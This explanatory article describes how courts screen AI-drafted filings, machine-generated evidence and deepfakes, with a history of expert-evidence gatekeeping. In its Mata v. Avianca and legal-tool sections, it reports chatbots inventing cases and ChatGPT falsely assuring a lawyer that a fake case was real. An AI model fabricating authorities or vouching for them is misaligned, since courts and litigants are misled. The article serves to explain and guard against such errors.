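# How Courts Screen AI-Generated Filings and Evidence

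## What courts screen and the rules they use

Parties to a lawsuit give the court arguments about what the law is and evidence about what happened. Judges don't take either entirely on trust. Gatekeeping is a judge's decision about whether anyone may use some material, made before the fact-finder (the jury in a jury trial, otherwise the judge) relies on it.

Generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video from a prompt) has changed what courts receive. Lawyers and people without lawyers use chatbots to draft filings, and some witnesses and experts use them to draft their evidence. Police forces and companies offer software-generated conclusions, and a recording that sounds like the defendant may come from a voice-cloning program. Most of the rules judges apply to this material are older than the technology, and much of the debate among rule-makers is about whether those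 rules, properly used, are enough.

### Four kinds of material

A filing is a document of argument or pleading that a party submits to a court. It isn't evidence. What can go wrong with one is clear from the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two judges in London dealt with lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI. A barrister seeking temporary housing for a client had cited a 2020 decision called El Gendi v Camden. No such case exists. The citation number that the barrister gave does exist, but it belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. A judge needs no witness to settle this sort of problem, only a database and the patience to open the judgment, since a search for the number alone would have turned up something real. (The same document also told the court that a council must house people in the client's position,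 where the statute says that it "may". Checking that authorities exist does not catch that.)

Testimony and expert reports are different because they often contain nothing to look up. Suppose a driver tells a solicitor that the other car "came out quickly", and a drafting tool turns this into "emerged at excessive speed and without warning". The new sentence may be true, but it is no longer what the witness said. Respondents to an English consultation feared that AI would "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The useful check is to find out how the statement was written and then question the witness.

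The Civil Justice Council, which ran that consultation and advises on civil justice in England and Wales, based its proposals on this difference. Its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) explains that a written legal argument is advocacy in the name of a regulated professional, whereas a witness statement or expert report ought to be somebody else's words. The Council's final report in October 2026 left legal argument to lawyers' existing duties and recommended that witnesses of fact and experts make declarations about AI, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

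With acknowledged machine output, the parties agree that software produced the item but dispute whether the software was right. Examples from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the evidence code of the US federal courts, include a program that compares two works of art for similarity and a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Cross-examining that witness achieves little, and nobody can cross-examine the program. The court therefore needs evidence about the method, above all a validation study, which tests the method on samples with known answers to measure how often it errs. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires reliability when an expert relies on such software, and a draft Rule 707 would extend that requirement to output offered without an expert.

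Courts also screen evidence that one side calls a deepfake, which is an image, video or audio file that someone made or altered with AI and presents as genuine. For example, the supposed speaker in a threatening voicemail may deny leaving it. The court then needs to know where the file came from, who has held it and what other evidence supports or contradicts it. An error rate doesn't answer those questions. Courts often look for clues in metadata, the embedded record of when and how a file was made, but the Civil Justice Council notes that AI is increasingly able to manipulate it.

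One document can raise several of these problems. If an engineer runs a simulation and has a chatbot write up the results, for example, the court has a method to test and a report whose authorship is in doubt.

### Why a language model invents a case

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, based on a very large body of writing. It writes by choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text so far, and repeating. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a mathematical paper prompted partly by invented references, points out that predicting text and generating it are in this sense the same operation, because the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. When a model is asked for a case that supports a proposition, the likely continuation has the form of a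 citation, with two parties, a court, a year and a number. The model learns this form well because citations are extremely regular. But the number that goes with particular parties is arbitrary, so if the model hasn't retained it, it can't work it out from the pattern of other citations.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this by comparing generating text with the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors. They prove that a model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when sorting, minus two correction terms, which are small when possible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For a birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays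 wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no mistakes. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different plausible titles, all wrong. Models are presumably prone to similar errors about obscure judgments that few people have discussed.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and some of it does reduce invention. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune models to score well on such tests are tuning them to guess. A fabricated authority (a cited case, statute or quotation that does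 not exist) is still not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A citation's convincing look gives a judge no evidence that the case exists, because the look is the part that the model learns best.

### What a signer already vouches for

Lawyers were answerable for false citations long before chatbots. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every pleading, written motion and other paper. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, anyone who presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", certifies, among other things, that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal contentions. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Under an earlier version, which the Supreme Court applied in a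 1991 decision available on Justia, the signature itself certified that the signer had read the document. Both versions apply regardless of how the signer produced the text.

English law achieves a similar result through professional duties. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and must not draft a contention they do not consider properly arguable. Solicitors have materially similar duties and remain accountable for work others do for them. In Ayinde, the High Court concluded that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. The judges thought this was no different from a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

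The two countries treat self-represented litigants, who appear without a lawyer, differently. Under Rule 11, they make the same certification as an attorney, although what counts as a reasonable inquiry may differ. In England, the professional codes don't apply to them. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but the Civil Justice Council acknowledges that judges cannot rely on their submissions as they can on a lawyer's. It adds that these litigants may use AI without appreciating the risks.

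In addition to these general duties, some courts have written rules specific to AI. A disclosure rule requires a filer or witness to say whether they used AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas, for example, requires the disclosure on the first page of a brief, under its own heading. A certification rule requires the signer to vouch for accuracy, whatever tool they used, so Rule 11 is a general certification rule. Some orders combine the two. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires filers who use generative AI to name the tool, identify the passages it generated and certify that they have verified every citation. Combining the two makes sense because a judge who has only a disclosure knows where to look more closely but not whether anyone checked the work.

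Courts enforce all of these duties through sanctions, which are penalties or corrective orders for misconduct in a case. In England, sanctions range from public criticism and orders to pay costs up to contempt of court proceedings. In the worst cases, the court can refer the matter to the police.

### Admissibility, weight and authentication

The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party resisting it is the opponent. Admissibility is whether the fact-finder may consider the item, and weight is how much it should count once admitted. The bar for admitting evidence in US federal courts is low. Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless some other rule excludes it. The judge may exclude relevant evidence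 if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. An opponent who fails to get an item excluded can still challenge its weight before the jury.

Authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is. In a 2011 North Carolina case summarised in the UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts*, a phone company employee and a detective identified a set of records as coming from Sprint/Nextel. That was enough to authenticate the records, but their accuracy was a question for the jury.

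Judges do not always separate authenticity from reliability. Rule 901(b)(9), one of the examples of authentication in the Federal Rules of Evidence, calls for evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result", which is a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss this provision. In one of them, a federal court in Louisiana considering Google Earth screenshots of a roof followed an appeals court's view that authenticating such images means establishing Google Earth's reliability and accuracy. But it is far easier to show that a picture came from Google Earth than to show that Google Earth is accurate. The same difficulty is more serious with a face match, because the printout can be authentic even when the match is wrong.

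### Two standards of proof

For most questions of admissibility, the judge must be persuaded by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the necessary fact is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court settled this in 1987. Authenticity ordinarily gets a lower test, the sufficient-evidence standard, under which the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable fact-finder to find the item genuine. A judge who thinks the item is fake must therefore still admit it if a reasonable juror could disagree.

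Suppose the woman who received the threatening voicemail offers it as evidence against her former business partner. Her bookkeeper, who spoke to the partner every week for six years, testifies that the voice is his. The federal rules expressly allow this kind of voice identification. The partner responds with phone records that show no call that day and an analyst who found traces of voice cloning. After hearing all the evidence, the judge puts the chance that the voicemail is genuine at 40%. Under the sufficient-evidence standard, the judge admits it because a reasonable juror could believe the bookkeeper, and the partner must then persuade the jury that it is a forgery. Under the preponderance standard, the judge keeps it from the jury because 40% is not enough.

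A draft Rule 901(c) would apply the higher standard once the opponent has produced actual evidence of fabrication. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reasons that someone who knows a voice well may honestly mistake a deepfake for the real thing, so recognition alone should not ordinarily be enough to overcome such evidence. This seems right for fakes, but it could keep out a genuine voicemail when the proponent has only the bookkeeper's testimony to authenticate it.

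Rule 104(a), which governs most admissibility decisions, does not state the preponderance standard, and this omission has contributed to confusion between the two standards. Some courts have wrongly applied the lower standard to requirements that called for the higher one. In May 2026 the Committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on adding the preponderance standard to the rule.

### Courts that seldom exclude

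Many of these rules are designed for trials in which a judge must shield a jury from bad evidence. Many civil-law systems, which are based on legal codes and are used in continental Europe and much of the rest of the world, rely on such rules far less. Their judges usually find the facts themselves, at least in civil cases, and a judge who must examine a recording to decide whether to exclude it will already have heard it. Germany's code of civil procedure requires the court to decide by its free conviction, based on the whole of the hearing and the evidence, and to give its reasons in the judgment. German courts typically appoint their own experts on technical questions. French civil judges can do the same, and the expert's conclusions do not bind them.

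Courts in these systems do exclude some evidence, including some that a party obtained unlawfully. But a German judge who doubted the voicemail would more likely send it to a court-appointed analyst than exclude it at the outset, and would then explain in the judgment how far to believe it. Most of the screening therefore happens in the choice of expert and in the written reasons, where an appeal court can examine it.

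## How well judges have screened scientific and expert evidence

Draft Rule 707 would apply to AI output the test that American judges already use for experts, so it matters how well that test has worked. Judges have screened scientific experts for a century. Researchers have questioned judges, read old trial transcripts and tracked what litigants did when the test changed. On this evidence, judges have been much stricter in civil lawsuits than in criminal trials, where they admitted bad forensic science for decades.

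### From counting heads to judging methods

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a trial judge's refusal to hear an expert on an early lie detector based on changes in blood pressure. The decision, Frye v. United States, required a scientific technique to have gained "general acceptance" in its field. Most American courts adopted this test, which spared judges from evaluating the science. A judge could more or less count the experts who accepted the technique, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The test's weakness is that those experts may practice the technique for a living.

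The Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts with Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The plaintiffs blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their evidence on causation because it came from animal studies, chemical comparisons and reanalyzed population data, which scientists did not generally accept as proof of causation. The Court held that Rule 702, which had governed expert testimony since 1975, contained no such test. Judges had to decide for themselves whether the testimony was reliable, and the Court suggested five things to consider:

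- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control its use
- how widely scientists in the field accept it

The list was meant to be flexible. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". The plaintiffs still lost when the case went back to the appeals court, which excluded their experts under the new test too, partly because the experts had done their research for the lawsuit and nobody had peer reviewed it.

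In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), a man blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. They also cited four studies of people, of which two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs and one involved people exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court found that the "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion was too large. It also held that appeals courts may overturn a judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same technique, and an appeals court may uphold both.

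Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen testimony to experts who rely on experience instead of science. In that case, a tire analyst had invented a four-factor test for ruling out underinflation, then discounted the results that pointed to it. The Court let judges apply the Daubert factors that suited the field. It wanted experts to work with the "same level of intellectual rigor" in court as others in their field do outside it.

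### Two rewrites of Rule 702

In 2000, rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702. An expert's testimony now had to rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Many judges still treated the sufficiency of the facts and the application of the methods as matters of weight for the jury. Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules since 1996, blames this partly on Daubert itself in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Judges inclined to admit an expert could quote Daubert's remark that cross-examination is how to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence, while stricter judges could cite its footnote requiring proof by a preponderance.

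The amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 that took effect on December 1, 2023 put the burden of proof in the rule's text. The proponent of expert testimony must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets every requirement. Some courts had left it to the jury to decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion and had applied the method reliably, and the Committee described those rulings as incorrect in its explanatory note. The amendment also directs judges to ask whether an expert's opinion goes further than the method allows.

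Forensic science prompted this work, but little of the new text addresses it. In 2016 Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic methods for the president's science advisers, called Capra to ask for standards. Capra drafted a separate rule, also numbered 707, that would have required empirical studies showing that a forensic method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The Committee rejected it, partly because it overlapped with Rule 702 and nobody had settled what "forensic" covered. The Justice Department opposed an explicit ban on overstated conclusions, and the Committee dropped that too, even though Capra had found in a survey of reported federal criminal cases that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of them. Under the note, forensic experts should still avoid claiming 100% certainty when their method is subjective, and judges should obtain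 an estimate of the error rate where possible.

### The English and Canadian tests

English criminal courts have no equivalent of Rule 702. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test in 2011, but the government declined to legislate. Since 2014 the Criminal Practice Directions have instead listed factors that a judge may consider. They include the quality of the expert's data, the margin of uncertainty, whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and whether the expert followed established practice or explained a departure from it. The factors resemble Daubert's, although a list of factors gives judges more discretion than a set of requirements.

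In Canada, R v Mohan (1994) requires expert evidence to be relevant and necessary, to come from a properly qualified expert and to break no other exclusionary rule. Necessity is a higher bar than Rule 702's requirement that the expert "help" the jury. White Burgess v Abbott and Haliburton (2015) added that experts must be able and willing to give the court fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. An American judge would usually leave an expert's partisanship for the jury to weigh. If evidence passes the Canadian tests, the judge then weighs the benefits of admitting it against the risks.

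### What judges understood

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, held structured telephone interviews with a stratified random sample of 400 state judges, asking what the Daubert factors meant and how the judges would use them. Only about one judge in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof by testing. About as few understood error rates. The judges found general acceptance, the old Frye test, the most useful factor.

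A telephone interview is a harsh test of anyone's grasp of the philosophy of science, and a judge might do much better with briefs, a hearing and two opposing experts. But the judge will get that help only if the opposing party can supply it. Without it, a judge who doesn't know what an error rate is probably wouldn't notice that nobody has offered one.

### Civil cases: stricter, and litigants noticed

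Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill analyzed 399 opinions by federal trial judges in civil cases between 1980 and 1999. In the four years before *Daubert*, the likelihood that an expert's reliability came up was between 68% and 71%, according to *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*. In the four years after, it was between 76% and 89%, and judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. These reported opinions may not resemble rulings that judges never wrote up. In a separate survey, federal judges also said they had become more likely to scrutinize experts before trial and less likely to admit their testimony.

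It is less clear that the wording of the test caused this. A defendant sued in a state court can often move the case to federal court if the parties come from different states. Federal courts have applied Daubert since 1993, while many states kept Frye. Defendants who think Daubert excludes more of the other side's experts have a reason to leave a Frye state, and that reason disappears if the state adopts Daubert. Connecticut did so in 1997, while New York kept Frye. *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) compared how often defendants moved injury and other tort cases to federal court in Connecticut and in a neighboring part of New York.

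Cheng and Yoon's yearly figures show that defendants moved an average of 0.31% of Connecticut's tort cases to federal court from 1994 to 1996 and 0.30% from 1998 to 2000. In the New York counties, the average rose from 0.57% to 0.71%. Connecticut's rate fell relative to New York's, as expected if Daubert were stricter, but with only one figure per region per year, the difference was not statistically significant. A larger comparison of 16 states also found no effect. Cheng and Yoon concluded that the choice between the tests made no practical difference, and that Daubert may have mattered mainly by alerting judges everywhere to junk science.

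In *The Stricter Standard* (2013), Jurs and DeVito used the same method on about 4 million cases and reached the opposite conclusion. Defendants in Frye states moved more cases to federal court once the federal courts adopted Daubert, then moved fewer when their own state followed. They also could not reproduce the earlier study's counts, and when they reran the Connecticut comparison with what they considered the right cases, the drop became significant. These findings make a small effect more likely than none. But both studies measure what defense lawyers expected judges to do, and neither shows whether the experts whom judges excluded were the unreliable ones.

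### Criminal cases: decades of bad testimony

The same rule appears to have had much less effect on prosecutors. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup et al., 2002) analyzed 372 federal and 321 state appeals in criminal cases from 1988 to 1999 and found that Daubert made no statistically significant difference to how often courts admitted experts. In 2000, law professor Michael Risinger compared reported civil and criminal rulings and found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's.

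A high admission rate is a problem only if the government's experts are unreliable. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) examined cases that gave reason to doubt them. They sought the trial transcripts of 156 people whom DNA testing later cleared and whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and they obtained 137. In 82 of these trials (60%), a prosecution analyst had drawn conclusions that misstated the data or had no data to support them. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 25 states, so the problem was not limited to a few analysts.

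The 1979 trial of Gary Dotson shows how sound laboratory work could become misleading testimony. An analyst told the jury that Dotson and the source of a semen sample both had type B blood, which 11% of white people share. But the alleged victim was also type B, and her fluids were mixed into the sample. Because all the type B material could have come from her, the test could not rule out any man, and the correct figure for possible sources was 100% of men.

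Garrett and Neufeld acknowledge that the 60% is not an estimate for criminal trials in general, because these trials all ended in wrongful convictions. Most of the convictions also date from the 1980s, before Daubert. They show how poorly judges and defense lawyers caught bad testimony then, but not whether Daubert improved matters.

The FBI's review of microscopic hair comparison avoids one of these problems because it did not select cases by whether the defendant later proved innocent. It covered cases, mainly from before 2000, in which FBI examiners had used hair to link a defendant to a crime. By April 2015 the reviewers had found erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials (96%) in which examiners testified against the defendant, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* (2015). They found errors in the trials of 33 of the 35 defendants sentenced to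 death. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), an announcement by the FBI, the Justice Department and two defense organizations, adds that 26 of 28 FBI analysts had made such errors in testimony or reports. Although these errors do not mean that the defendants were innocent, they do show that judges across the country let juries hear claims that the FBI later disowned.

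Appellate courts did not reliably catch the problem either. In a Montana case that Garrett and Neufeld describe, the head of the state laboratory, with no supporting data, put the chance of another person having matching head and pubic hair at one in ten thousand. The state's supreme court cited that figure as independent evidence of guilt when it rejected a challenge to other invalid testimony, and DNA later cleared the defendant.

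### Two scientific reports and the courts' response

In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee reported to Congress that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. The committee wanted an independent federal agency to set standards, including for what experts may say in court, but Congress never created one.

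The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed in 2016 with a report on methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or the marks a gun leaves on a bullet. PCAST asked whether anyone had measured how often examiners were wrong. For firearms, it found only one properly designed study, which reported a false match in about one comparison in a hundred. Most of the others let examiners find matches by elimination, which they can't do in real casework. Even in the properly designed study, examiners could answer "inconclusive". If they do this with hard comparisons, they make few false matches without showing that they can judge those comparisons correctly. PCAST concluded that a single study was not enough to establish the method's validity.

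In *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments*, Garrett, Tucker and colleagues (2023) collected more than a century of court rulings on firearms comparison. Over half came after the 2009 report, so lawyers and judges were evidently paying more attention. Challenges rose sharply after PCAST's report. Most failed, but judges increasingly limited what examiners could say. In 2019, after a long hearing with research scientists, a judge in Washington, D.C., allowed an examiner to testify only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge casing. Maryland's highest court imposed a similar limit in 2023, and a Chicago trial judge excluded firearms testimony entirely that year.

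A second large study reported false matches in under 1% of comparisons. In its unpublished results, examiners who saw the same items again changed their conclusions 21% to 38% of the time, and two examiners who saw the same items disagreed 32% to 69% of the time. The false-match rate can still be low because an examiner may switch between "inconclusive" and a definite answer without declaring a false match. A jury that hears only the false-match rate will overestimate how dependable an examiner's answer is.

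Garrett, Tucker and colleagues see a slow shift toward science in this history. Capra is more pessimistic, and recalls that the Committee recognized that most courts had not moved from precedent in response to either report. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a response. Most judges still let firearms examiners testify, but many now limit the conclusions examiners can present, seven years or more after scientists explained the problem.

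### What can be said for the record

Some of the benefits of screening would not appear in a count of rulings, because a lawyer who expects the judge to examine an expert's method has a reason to drop a weak expert or pay for better work before trial. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but Jurs and DeVito's results suggest that defendants took the stricter test seriously enough to change courts for it.

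Some disciplines have also improved. Garrett and Neufeld consider DNA analysis a model for other fields. Public institutions funded the early research on it and set standards for declaring a match. Since 2020 the Justice Department has barred firearms examiners in federal cases from claiming a zero error rate or a "reasonable degree" of certainty, a phrase courts had earlier encouraged. Judges deserve part of the credit for this change. In 2005 Nancy Gertner, a federal judge in Boston, refused to let an examiner claim a match to the exclusion of every other gun in the world, and the FBI later abandoned that claim.

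The department's reforms don't bind state experts, and defendants can't enforce them. They still allow a "source identification", which is supposed to mean less than a match to one gun and no other. Capra heard the difference explained at four meetings and never understood it, and he reasonably doubts that jurors will.

### The first results since 2023

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 is a new test of whether rewording a rule changes what judges do. In *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation*, Ta, Burns and Azih (2025) compared 55 written rulings from 2022 with 31 from 2024, all from the four busiest federal districts for patent cases.

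| Patent rulings on experts | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admitted the testimony | 45% | 42% |
| Excluded it outright | 22% | 3% |
| Admitted part, excluded part | 33% | 56% |
| Appeared to put the burden on the challenger | 56% | 31% |
| Cited case law favoring admission | 35% | 13% |

The judges' language moved toward the amended rule, but the share of experts they fully admitted hardly changed. Nearly half of the 2024 rulings still referred to the 2000 version of the rule without acknowledging the amendment.

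*Patent damages* (2025), a larger count by the consultancy CRA, tracked rulings on experts who calculate damages in patent cases. Judges excluded or limited the expert's testimony in 46% of these rulings in 2024, compared with about 41% in each of the two previous years. With roughly 160 rulings a year, chance could easily produce a five-point gap. CRA also quotes judges in other kinds of cases who wrote that they would have ruled the same way under the old text of the rule.

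Lawyers who represent corporate defendants are more enthusiastic about the amendment to Rule 702. In *The Early Returns Are In*, the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice describes a "major impact". Mickus, Gray and colleagues, in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, say arguably ten federal appeals courts now apply the rule as its drafters intended. They are looking at appellate doctrine, which can change well before the average trial ruling does. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which also welcomes the amendment, describes a trial judge who still felt bound by earlier appellate decisions to "favor admission over exclusion".

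So far, the amendment seems to have changed how judges explain their rulings more than how they rule, at least in patent cases. Patent litigants generally have money and opposing experts, so these counts can't show whether judges have become stricter about forensic testimony in criminal trials, where the drafters most wanted change.

### Failures that could recur with AI

Judges screened forensic science poorly in large part because they deferred to precedent. In 2005 Judge Gertner limited the firearms testimony but admitted the rest, noting that no court since Daubert had excluded such testimony and that some had barely examined it. A person interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* criticized Kentucky's highest court for accepting hair comparison without a hearing because courts had long admitted it unchallenged. Deferring to precedent would be worse with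 AI because software changes. A judge can learn little about a new version of a face-matching program from a ruling on an earlier one, since the developer may have trained the new version on different photographs. Yet the ruling will be easier to find and cite than a new validation study.

Unequal resources are a harder problem, because improving a rule's wording doesn't give defendants money for experts. Defense experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials that Garrett and Neufeld reviewed, and courts frequently refuse to fund experts for defendants who can't pay. Testing a program may require engineers, computing time and the developer's cooperation as well as a rival expert. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that courts have refused to order disclosure of DNA-analysis software under both Frye and Daubert, so the choice of admissibility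 test may not improve access much.

Judges may also continue to treat reliability as a question of weight for the jury. At the 1987 trial of an innocent defendant in West Virginia, the defense tried to exclude a blood-type chart containing a false statistic. The judge admitted it, explaining, "That's something the jury will have to determine." A judge who leaves reliability to the jury relies on cross-examination to expose the flaws, which won't work if the only witness who can testify about a face match is the officer who ran the search.

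## Checking whether the authorities in a filing are real

Checking a citation takes much less expertise than judging an expert's method, because anyone who can find the judgment can read it. The number of citations makes the task difficult, however, and the quickest check, confirming that the case exists, misses many of the mistakes that language models make. A full check means confirming that the authority exists, contains the quoted words, supports the point and is still good law.

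### What each step catches

An American case citation gives the parties' names, a volume and first page in a series of law reports, the court and the year. To check that the case exists, someone enters the volume and page in a database and compares the name of the case that comes up with the name in the filing. This catches invented cases, including those that borrow a real case's number, as the housing citation in Ayinde did. The check usually takes a minute or two and requires no legal training, so a clerk, a program or the litigant can do it.

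A failed search does not prove that a case is fake. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of the missing citations used reference numbers that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant subscription services, assign to cases. Commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query, so a litigant without a subscription may be unable to confirm that a real case exists. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly every judgment since 2001. One Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

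The next step is to check the quotation. If the full text is available, a program or a clerk can search it for the quoted words in a few minutes. A mismatch deserves a second look before anyone alleges fabrication, because lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues found that one of the older briefs quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when it had written "so abstract and sweeping".

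Deciding whether the case supports the point takes more work. Someone with legal training has to read the relevant pages and separate what the court decided from what a party argued or a lower court had held. The opponent has the strongest motive to do this and probably knows the area of law, but their client pays for the time. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters in a public tracker of AI errors, somebody cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

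The last step uses a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and warns if a court has overruled it. The main ones, Shepard's and KeyCite, belong to LexisNexis and Westlaw, and CourtListener offers no equivalent warning. A lawyer still needs to interpret a citator's warning, because the later court may have rejected only a point that the filing doesn't rely on.

These checks take the least work for the lawyer who signs the filing. A lawyer who opened a case to write the sentence citing it has already done most of the checking. A judge or clerk who starts from the finished brief has to do it from scratch, and will usually do so only for the citations that matter to the outcome.

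### How the cases in Mata v. Avianca came to light

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyer Peter LoDuca filed a response citing decisions that supposedly extended the deadline. His colleague Steven Schwartz had written it using ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine, and LoDuca had reviewed it only for style.

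Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases it cited, and they listed seven by name. Judge Castel recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that he ran his own search and also failed to find several of them. He ordered LoDuca to file copies of the cases.

LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The longest, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, begins as a claim over the death of a George Varghese and turns into a complaint by an Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Its docket number belonged to a different case. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that no one named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. Another excerpt cited itself as precedent. Varghese also cited several real but irrelevant cases, which a reader spot-checking them would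 have found in any database.

The lawyers made things worse at almost every stage. LoDuca got extra time to produce the cases by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz had looked for Varghese, found nothing and kept quiet. Neither admitted that the cases were bogus until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why the court shouldn't sanction him. Schwartz then swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but conceded at the hearing that he had found nothing anywhere else. He had even asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it said yes. In his first affidavit, he presented this answer as having misled him, but in his second, he presented it as having confirmed his suspicions.

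Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April. The original citations were careless, but much of the evidence of bad faith came from what the lawyers did after Avianca challenged those citations.

Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its text and linked its citations to other fake cases, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they had replaced the text with an image. Both services now put a notice on decisions that discuss fabricated authorities and try not to link those citations, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same number. Anyone checking whether a case exists should therefore read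 the name on the judgment rather than rely on a link.

### Tools built for legal research

Schwartz used a general chatbot with no access to a legal database. Legal publishers sell tools that search the publisher's own collection and give the documents they find to a language model as the basis for its answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes outright invention less likely, but the tool can still find the wrong document or the model can misread the right one.

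Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or adapted most of the 202 questions, registered the full set publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick ones the tools would fail, and graded the answers by hand. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate, partly because it wrote the longest answers. Lexis+ AI did best overall, with 65% of its answers correct and properly supported.

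These percentages measure faulty answers, although they are often misread as the share of cases that the tools invented. Many of the faults involved real cases. One Westlaw answer attributed to the Supreme Court the exact opposite of what it had decided. Lexis+ AI described a California rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by a Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI produced a real case by another judge, probably because one of the parties was called William Luther.

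The products in that test are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the test predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. More recent tests measure other things.

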